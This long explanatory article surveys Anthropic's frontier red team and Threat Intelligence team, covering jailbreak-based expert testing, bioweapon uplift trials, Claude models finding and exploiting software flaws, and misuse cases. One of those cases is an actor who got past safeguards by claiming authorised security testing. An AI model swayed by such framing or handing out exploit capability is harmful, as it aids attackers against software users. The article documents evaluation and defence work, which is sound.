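# Anthropic's frontier red team and its public reports on misuse of Claude

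## The two teams behind the reports

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, programs that write text and computer code on request. Two of its teams publish security writing about Claude. The frontier red team tests how the models could help someone cause harm, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. The Threat Intelligence team looks for people already misusing Claude, closes their accounts, and describes some of the cases in threat reports.

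These publications rest on different kinds of evidence, which readers can easily confuse. Red-team results come from experiments in which researchers choose the task, decide which protections to leave on, and can repeat the test on the next model. The researchers learn what Claude can do under those conditions, but not whether anyone will seriously try it. Threat reports describe real attempts to misuse the ordinary commercial product with its protections running. They are therefore better evidence of what happens in the world, though a large drawback is that Anthropic can only report the misuse it noticed.

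### How the frontier red team began

In computer security, a red team attacks its own organisation, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real intruder does. Goldman (2025) reported in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, a profile for *Fortune*, that Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's team, sees its purpose as protecting society from the company's own product, whereas a conventional red team protects a company from outsiders.

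According to the CV Graham submitted when he testified to the US Congress, he earned a degree in economics and an Oxford doctorate on machine learning, advised the British prime minister on AI and technology security from July 2020 to July 2022, and has headed the frontier red team since November 2022. He still held the post in 2026, when he argued in the Fox Business interview *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that models should be tested early.

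The team appears to be somewhat newer than the title. In July 2023, Anthropic said in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* that it was "building up" a research team, and asked technical researchers to apply. Later that year it told the British government, in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, that a former UK official on its technical staff led the work and was "launching a new research team". Anthropic did not name the official, but the description fits Graham. Most likely, Graham arrived in November 2022 with an assignment and a team formed around it during 2023.

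Anthropic published the July post five days after it joined a set of commitments at the White House, which included security testing for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. In the method the post describes, specialists with decades of experience in a field first work out a threat model, which covers what information is dangerous, which pieces someone would have to combine to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the answers would need to be. They then spend a hundred hours or more with the model and learn to jailbreak it, which means wording requests so that it answers what it would normally refuse. Finally, the team turns the specialists' knowledge into automated tests that it can repeat on later models. Anthropic tried the method on biology first and decided to scale up the work based on the results.

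This kind of test, called a capability evaluation, checks what a model can do under controlled conditions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, the researchers give Claude deliberately insecure software and see whether it can break in and retrieve a hidden code.

The team also measures uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI model than without it. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes small trials in which all participants were given the same planning task, but some had Claude and others had only the internet. The uplift was the difference in scores. The Threat Intelligence team uses the same word, but nobody can rerun a real crime without the AI. In the September 2026 threat report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), uplift is therefore an investigator's estimate, which may be good but is made without a comparison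 group, of how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

### Staff and reporting lines

The red team has stayed small. In December 2024, Sam Schechner of the *Wall Street Journal* put it at 11 people, according to a summary on Ben's Bites, an AI news site. Goldman put it at about 15 researchers in September 2025, and Graham's CV gives the same number plus dozens of outside contractors. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* gave a total of about 30 people for the red team and two other research teams combined.

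Its members have varied backgrounds. Keane Lucas, who presented Claude's results in hacking contests at the DEF CON convention in August 2025, is a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Goldman also mentions a bioengineering expert and three physicists. Graham told Goldman that he values "craftiness" above any particular field, and that the people who join are probably more convinced than most that AI models will keep getting better. Readers of the team's forecasts might keep that in mind, since a group that selects for a belief about the future will tend to find it plausible.

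*Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), a recruiting post by a team member, described small sub-teams for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, alongside engineers who build and run the evaluations. Most staff then worked on the American West Coast, with some on the East Coast and a couple in London. Anthropic's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, listed San Francisco as the only location and a salary between $320,000 and $850,000.

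The frontier red team had an unusual place in the company. It answered to Jack Clark, a co-founder who ran the policy division, and had explicit instructions to publicise its findings. Goldman reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their red teams closer to technical security and research, and Anthropic's other safety teams also answer to its technical leadership. Clark called the frontier red team's placement a "very intentional decision". Heaton described the team slightly differently, as a technical team inside both the policy and research organisations. Both descriptions suit a group whose tests feed into release decisions and whose findings go to governments. Jen Weedon, who researches AI red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the arrangement likely gives Anthropic leverage in Washington.

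In March 2026, Anthropic moved the red team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, along with one team that studies how people use AI and another that studies its economic effects. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported the move on 11 March. The red team still answers to Clark, who leads the Institute under the new title of head of public benefit. In the same announcement, Anthropic put Sarah Heck in charge of Public Policy, which promotes the company's positions on matters such as export controls. On paper, the red team is now separate from the staff who deal with lawmakers.

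It is hard to tell how much this changed in practice. The 2026 job advertisement places the team within the Policy organisation, though Anthropic may have written it before the move. In June 2026 Anthropic labelled a post on cyber threats both "Policy" and "Frontier Red Team".

### A change in the stated mission

In August 2025 the team started its own blog, Red. Anthropic said the blog would cover what advanced models mean for national security, and promised analysis of "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and autonomous systems" for policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers. "Autonomous systems" is the least precise of these terms. It seems to include the month Claude spent running a small shop in Anthropic's office, and perhaps an experiment in which Claude helped staff operate a robot dog.

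By late 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page listed the team's areas as "cybersecurity, national security, and autonomous systems". The list no longer included biosecurity, and national security, which had previously described all of the team's work, was now one item. Anthropic's research page still had the older wording in November 2025, so the company made the change some time in the following year.

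Anthropic is still concerned about biology. "National security" is wide enough to include it, and the September 2026 threat report has a category for biological misuse. But the red team's output seems to have moved towards software. The four posts at the top of its page in late 2026 are about cryptographic proofs about language models, the formal verification of software, the origins of a cryptographic standard, and a scanner that finds flaws in open-source code. The year's focus in the 2026 job advertisement was self-improving and highly autonomous systems. Anthropic has also included "prototyping defenses" in the team's mission, which takes it some way beyond testing.

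### Whether the team can hold up a release

The red team's tests are a formal part of how Anthropic releases models. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires stricter protection for any model that comes near a set threshold, and the red team runs evaluations that show how near a model is. Goldman reported that the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3. That meant tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and blocks on questions that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon.

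There is little public evidence on whether the red team can stop a release, which is a greater power than setting its conditions. *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's account of a *TIME* investigation, reports that Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days in February 2025 after a worrying test result. Red-team findings can therefore delay a model, but the account attributes the delay to the company, and who made the decision remains unclear. Anthropic's job advertisement promises recruits that their work will "inform decisions at the highest levels of the company", which is less than making those decisions, and none of these descriptions mentions a veto.

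In March 2025, a month after the delay, Anthropic wrote that the testing "helps us move faster, not slower", because a company that has settled its tests and thresholds in advance can proceed with more confidence. A ten-day delay is consistent with that claim, but a long delay in the face of a competitor's launch would not be. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, similarly told Goldman that the test is whether Anthropic will put its business second when its policy team raises a legitimate national security concern, and that nobody can know that yet.

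### From detection to publication

The Threat Intelligence team belongs to a different part of Anthropic, the Safeguards organisation. Safeguards are the measures that refuse, block or detect harmful use of Claude. Jacob Klein leads the team. According to a biography from SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, he was a threat intelligence manager at Google during the 2020 US election and the Covid pandemic, and later built the trust and safety department of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Klein also speaks for the team in public. He told a security conference in April 2026 that his job was "to find bad actors and understand what they're doing", according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026). In September he explained the team's newest report to reporters, as in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

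On the team's own page, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Much of the detection is automatic. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers, which are versions of Claude that screen requests and answers during a conversation, each watching for one type of violation. If a classifier flags an apparent attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude away from it and, in a narrow set of cases, can stop the answer. To catch misuse that looks harmless one message at a time, Anthropic uses software to summarize each interaction and then examines an account's summaries together. Several hundred political posts from one account, for example, may amount to a propaganda campaign even if each post looks harmless by itself.

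The team's investigators look for misuse that these systems miss. They look for accounts with unusual spikes of activity, check outside reports about attackers against Anthropic's own records, and watch the social media channels and hacker forums where criminals talk. Outside help can be decisive. When North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, only about 10% of what the investigators saw looked suspicious, one team member recalled in an August 2025 company video (the transcript is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI data). The rest looked like a programmer's ordinary work. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company first found these accounts through public reporting on the scheme, then found more through private exchanges with partners.

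Next an investigator reviews the activity to establish what the person was doing and how. This work often extends beyond the platform, and Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* lists dark web monitoring among the duties. In one case, somebody had used Claude to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Investigators found advertisements for the ransomware on underground forums and matched them to the activity on Claude, which showed them that the code they had seen was for sale.

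Anthropic gives many of the actors it catches a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number, which it can assign without knowing who they are. GTG-2002 is a criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms, and GTG-1002 is the Chinese group in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

Attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, is harder, and analysts usually attach a level of confidence to it. Anthropic attempts it only where it thinks the evidence allows, and the exact wording matters. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that its attribution of GTG-20006, an espionage actor, was "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. This means that Anthropic's evidence fits what others have already concluded, which is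 a weaker claim than saying the actor was Midnight Blizzard.

Then Anthropic bans the accounts. The people behind them can still try to register again or turn to another company's model, so the team also shares indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a web domain, a network address or a file fingerprint, that let others look for the same attacker. One such indicator is a web domain imitating the French national police, which a credit-card fraudster in the September 2026 report had registered. In the August 2025 video, the team said it has agreements with a number of companies and governments, and hands over specific network and email addresses so that other platforms can find the same people and remove them.

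Anthropic also uses what it learns from a case to improve its safeguards. After banning the accounts of GTG-2002, it began to develop a classifier for that type of activity, worked on another detection method, and shared technical indicators with partners. Outsiders seldom learn how well such improvements work.

Publication is the last step, and Anthropic publishes only some cases. It lists earlier threat reports from March, August and November 2025, and its September 2026 report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The delay before publication varies considerably. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its report in November. A case from December 2025 could have gone unpublished for nine months, although authorities and partners may have heard about it much sooner.

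The team also picks cases because they are interesting. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel activity it has identified. In the video, Klein described sophisticated misuse as very rare. The number of cases in successive reports therefore doesn't show whether misuse is common or growing, because it depends on how many investigators were looking, what they caught, and what they thought worth reporting.

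The two teams' work overlaps. Klein's staff also do red-teaming to find new ways around Anthropic's safeguards, according to the SANS biography. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a study of hundreds of banned accounts, which are Threat Intelligence material, but it was published under the frontier red team's label. A red-team job advertisement on The Rundown AI's jobs board, meanwhile, includes a project to spot AI-run businesses among real users. The team named on a publication therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is based on an experiment or on real cases.

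### Other terms that recur

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Each technique has a number, which security teams use to identify the same behaviour across different reports. Phishing, which means sending fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, is T1566.

The researcher Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 to grade influence operations, campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Its six steps measure how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. The lowest is for fake profiles on one platform that only repost each other, and the highest is for campaigns that provoke a change of government policy or a call to violence.

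Dual use describes knowledge or tools that can be used for both harmless and harmful ends. Hacking is the standard example, because a tester probing an employer's network and a thief may ask Claude for the same code. GTG-2002 exploited this by telling Claude that its work was authorised security testing. Defenders need the same help as attackers, which is the reason the Threat Intelligence team gave in its video for not simply forbidding Claude to discuss hacking.

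Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. A developer might send Claude millions of questions and use the replies to teach a cheaper model. Companies do this routinely with their own models. Anthropic treats it as misuse when outsiders do it to Claude without permission. The September 2026 report covers it along with hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons.

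## The red team's biology tests, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first red-team project was on biology, so the team's warnings on this subject have had the most time to prove right or wrong. In a July 2023 post about the project, Anthropic said that "top biosecurity experts" had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing whether its model would give out harmful biological information, including help with acquiring a weapon. They used a private interface without the monitoring that applied to the public.

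Anthropic did not name the experts, but in the copy of its post in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Frontier Threats Assessment (2023)*, the word "experts" links to the website of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), Casagrande told a US Senate forum that Anthropic had approached the firm to red-team its models. Gryphon began working with AI developers in February 2023, which fits the six-month period Anthropic gave.

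Casagrande's staff wrote several dozen questions about what someone would need to know to make and use a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they got almost every question right at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always. The firm also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found the risk low, and that a year later, models that could truly help an attacker might already be available.

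Anthropic's conclusions were similar. Its best models could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was rare in most of the areas studied but more common in others, and larger models did better. The company judged that a model without protections could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and might enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fast, and could become real risks in two to three years. It also reported that changing how the model was trained and filtering its answers made harmful information harder to get.

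Anthropic did not publish the supporting evidence, so readers of the post could not learn which areas worried the experts or how often the model was right. It called the details "highly sensitive" and briefed governments and other AI companies instead.

The project also didn't compare the model with other sources of information. An expert can establish that a model knows something dangerous, but an attacker might find the same thing with a search engine or in a library. Casagrande described an early attempt at this comparison. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked with Gryphon and had teams plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the science. However, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites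 a 2023 experiment of similar design, probably the same one, as finding no statistically significant difference between the plans.

### The ten-day delay and the March 2025 post

In February 2025, five members of the red team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they received the results of a controlled trial. According to Hvylya's retelling of the *TIME* investigation, the results indicated that the next version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. The five returned to their hotel room and spent hours going over the data, but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic then delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days.

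Anthropic then released the model without the stricter protections, which it had not yet used on any model. Its progress post in March covered a year of work and four model releases but left out the delay. In the post, Anthropic judged that Claude showed "early warning" signs overall. Claude had expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, and its hacking skills had reached roughly undergraduate level, but Anthropic did not yet consider the risk to national security substantially higher.

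Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading virologists to comfortably beating them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It was still worse than human experts at reading scientific figures.

The post described small uplift trials with Anthropic employees and outsiders from the contractor Sepal AI. Participants with access to Claude seemed to write better plans for acquiring a weapon, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Outside specialists disagreed about how much the model had improved. Anthropic concluded that Claude could not reliably guide a malicious novice, but that its models were getting closer to the threshold for stricter safeguards, which it adopted two months later.

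### The trial behind the stricter safeguards

An uplift trial compares people who use a model with people who don't, a comparison the 2023 project lacked. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic recruited participants through Sepal AI and another contractor, Mercor, and formed groups of eight to ten. Everyone had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic used this version because refusals would have hidden what the model could contribute. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

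In the model's system card, the document of test results published with a release, Anthropic reported that the control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic gave the uplift, the ratio of the two averages, as 2.53, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the February scare, had an uplift of 1.53 under an updated version of Deloitte's rubric.

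Anthropic's threat analysis treated an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, and every participant, with or without Claude, made critical errors, but Anthropic still adopted the stricter safeguards.

Most of the tests are meant to rule danger out, so a low score clears a model, but a high score only means that Anthropic can't be sure. Anthropic considered 2.53 too close to the threshold to rule danger out. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, although the model still made serious errors. The model scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks that it carried out itself, where Anthropic counts a score above 0.8 as a sign of dangerous capability. Anthropic called its decision precautionary and never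 said that it had shown Opus 4 to be dangerous.

The ratio is imprecise. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group, but doesn't explain what the margin represents. If it is the standard deviation among participants, then with about nine people in a group, each average is uncertain by four or five points. The true ratio could then easily be anywhere between 2 and a little over 3, a range that includes the 2.8 line. If the margin applies to the averages themselves, the range is much wider.

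The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. Participants with Opus 4 scored 38 points more than those without it. If the control group had scored 40% and the gap had been the same, the uplift would have been just under 2, and Opus 4 would have looked much safer.

The trial measures the quality of a written plan. An uplift of 2.5 does not mean that an attack becomes two and a half times as likely to happen or to succeed. Participants don't have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work or persist through months of failure, and Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations. The result also doesn't measure what an ordinary customer would get from Claude with its protections on.

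Laboratory trials come closer to the real problem, and so far their results are weaker. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested to Anthropic that tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, may be less of a barrier than many believe. A pilot with eight people doing basic tasks can't settle that, and Anthropic agreed to co-sponsor a larger study.

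In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory and found no statistically significant overall advantage for those with language models. Their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (worse performance with the models) to 2.62.

### Criticism from several directions

Three weeks after the Opus 4 release, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the decision for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They complained that Anthropic had not explained where its thresholds came from, and they were puzzled by the upper one, a fivefold uplift. With a control group at 25%, that would require a score of 125%. The scale may go above 100%, but Anthropic did not give its range.

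Ho and Berg accepted that publishing some details could help an attacker. But the range of possible scores is hardly such a detail, and without basic information like this, outsiders can do little more than take a company's word. Ho and Berg also said that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because safeguards interfere with business. Anthropic's finding went against that incentive here, which counts somewhat in its favour.

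Their other main criticism was that the tests barely address the physical obstacles. Writing a plan requires neither manual skill nor access to an equipped laboratory, which sceptics consider the hardest parts. Ho and Berg were not sure the sceptics are right, since many people already have laboratory access and expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles.

They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adopting the safeguards. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule the danger out, which is true if the evidence of safety is weak.

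Ho and Berg also found that Anthropic reported more biological evaluations than its competitors, with ten for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. That seems slightly unfair to Meta, since Ho and Berg mention an uplift trial of its earlier Llama 3 model.

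Other critics think tests like these understate the danger. In a paper for RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who succeeded at complex chemistry while building a bomb.

In June 2026 an anonymous biologist made the opposite criticism in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on the Cremieux blog. The biologist accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering about biology without showing that it understands the subject, and argues that more intelligence alone will not produce sudden leaps because biological progress is gradual and depends on slow experiments. The biologist also says that Claude Fable 5's safeguards were strict enough to block undergraduate coursework.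 Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, sponsored the post, and the biologist relies on two Mechanize essays.

The author's most specific evidence concerns BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems that Anthropic had released two months earlier. The author reported finding, in about an hour, a supposedly human dataset made up of mouse genes, a sample with no trace of its alleged contaminant, and answer keys in a suspiciously neat order. The author argued that if Anthropic was this careless with a public benchmark, nobody should trust the weapons tests it keeps private, but conceded that some of the criticisms might be mistaken.

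But the red team did not make this benchmark. *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) is by a researcher on Anthropic's discovery team, and the 99 questions test whether Claude can analyse biological data, not whether it can help with a weapon. Outside experts wrote the questions, and Anthropic says it removed four faulty ones. Any remaining errors reflect badly on the company's quality control, but they are poor evidence about an uplift trial that other people designed and Deloitte graded. The author's objection that outsiders cannot inspect the data, outputs or grading of the weapons tests is stronger, and Ho and Berg make essentially the same complaint.

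### Where the evidence stood in 2026

Anthropic did not repeat the Opus 4 trial for each stronger model. In its February 2026 risk report, it used the 2.53 figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as well, explaining that it saves these expensive trials for weaker models whose status is in doubt. A model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets the stricter safeguards automatically. This is sensible for deciding on protections, but the best-known number is therefore weak evidence of how much help the newer models give. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and admitted significant uncertainty about how test scores translate into help for a real attacker.

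It did run a different trial, on virology, for Claude Mythos Preview. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the group with the model, according to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the system card. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Better models thus seem to remove some, but not all, of the errors that had spoiled earlier plans.

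*CB Threat Models*, from the same notes, reports that Mythos Preview had probably crossed Anthropic's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. In July 2023, the company expected serious risk within two to three years. It considers that forecast about right, although the laboratory trials have not confirmed it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's August risk report, said that from May 2025, when the safeguards began, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that vetted them could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it changed its February rating from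 very low to low.

Anthropic has meanwhile turned to the harder question of whether a model could substitute for the scarce experts needed to create a new kind of weapon. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the website of a group called MCNAIR, agrees based on the public evidence, but notes that the finding depends on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to check for other dangers, but disclosed no such check for biology or chemistry.

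## The red team's hacking tests and Claude Mythos

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology. Researchers can give Claude a real program and see whether it breaks in, but they can't let volunteers build a weapon to see how much Claude helps them. Within about a year, the red team's tests went from school exercises to the browsers and operating systems most people use, and outsiders could check at least some of the results.

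### From student exercises to Firefox

In the March 2025 progress post, Anthropic based its "undergraduate" rating on capture-the-flag exercises. In less than a year, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of a set written for high school competitions to nearly all of it. On Cybench, another public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the exercises within five attempts, up from about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier. Because a model may have seen the answers to public exercises during training, the team also wrote new ones, and the results convinced the team that the improvement was real.

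Claude was much weaker at complete operations. The team worked with Carnegie Mellon University to test it on simulated networks of about 50 computers. At that stage, Claude could not carry out an attack on one by itself, but it succeeded when researchers gave it a purpose-built set of software tools.

During 2025 the team also entered Claude in hacking competitions meant mainly for humans. According to Anthropic, Claude often placed in the top 25% but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. These rankings depend on who else entered, and "often" doesn't specify how many times Claude placed lower.

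That summer, researchers at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-create attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Defenders do this to find weak points, and they repeat the attack after each repair to see whether it worked. In Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, PNNL estimates that the work took three hours instead of multiple weeks. Apparently nobody timed a human team on the same task, and Claude again relied on tools the researchers had prepared. But when one tool failed, Claude noticed and found another way to do the same job.

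By late 2025, Claude could reproduce nearly all the known flaws in CyberGym, a public benchmark, and the team wanted a harder test. It chose Firefox, a complex browser that security researchers have examined for years. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes what Claude Opus 4.6 found there in two weeks.

The team started with old versions of Firefox, where Claude rediscovered many known flaws. Since Claude might have read about those in training, the team moved on to the current version and asked it to find new ones. Claude reported the first after twenty minutes. The team sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, and 22 of them described vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed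 in all of 2025.

An attacker also needs an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of the flaw. The team had Claude try to write one several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and got two. Both worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some normal protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Anthropic concluded in March 2026 that defenders had the advantage because Claude was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but it thought this gap was unlikely to last very long.

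### What the team reported about Mythos Preview

The gap lasted about a month. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had decided not to release publicly. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to.

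The clearest comparison is a repeat of the Firefox experiment. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and got part of the way on 29 more. If the team kept the original conditions, these exploits also targeted a browser without its sandbox. In a separate case, Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox.

The team also runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure they cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. That is a small share of the roughly 7,000 starting points, but the team tried each only once, and an attacker could try repeatedly.

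The team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, then used a short paragraph to ask the model to find a new vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files. A final copy then threw out findings that were real but trivial.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model found it in a batch of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, though the team thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it. It found another flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, but could not write a working exploit. The most alarming case was in FreeBSD, another operating system, where the model by itself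 wrote an exploit that gives a stranger full control of a server.

Carlini and colleagues also mention Anthropic engineers without formal security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The anecdote is striking, but it isn't an uplift trial, and engineers at an AI company aren't typical novices.

Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for any of this. The team attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which other developers are also pursuing.

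### Who got access, and why

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

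Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was a primary reason for its restricted release. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on the project, Anthropic said that no AI developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

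On 6 October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with a wider programme, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Glasswing members moved into one of these levels, and the programme covers newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own trials of Mythos. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

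AISI also used a simulated company network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over everything, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16. The increase from 16 steps to 22 looks much less like a sudden jump than the increase from 2 exploits to 181, probably in part because a test that counts only complete successes can make steady progress look abrupt.

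The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version solved the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

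Mozilla's experience is the strongest support for Anthropic's account. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws that were fixed in Firefox 150, compared with 22 vulnerabilities found by Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. According to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*, Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla wrote in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that only months earlier, AI-written security reports had mostly been "unwanted slop".

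Mozilla attributes part of this improvement to software that lets a model run the code and discard any suspicion it can't reproduce. Its earlier trials with older models had produced too many false alarms. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, so the advantage was in how many flaws were found and how quickly.

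Daniel Stenberg had a much less impressive result. He leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. Stenberg signed up for access through the Linux Foundation and, after waiting for weeks, accepted a scan that someone else ran for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that his security team agreed with one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos was notably better than the AI tools he already used, and called the hype mainly marketing.

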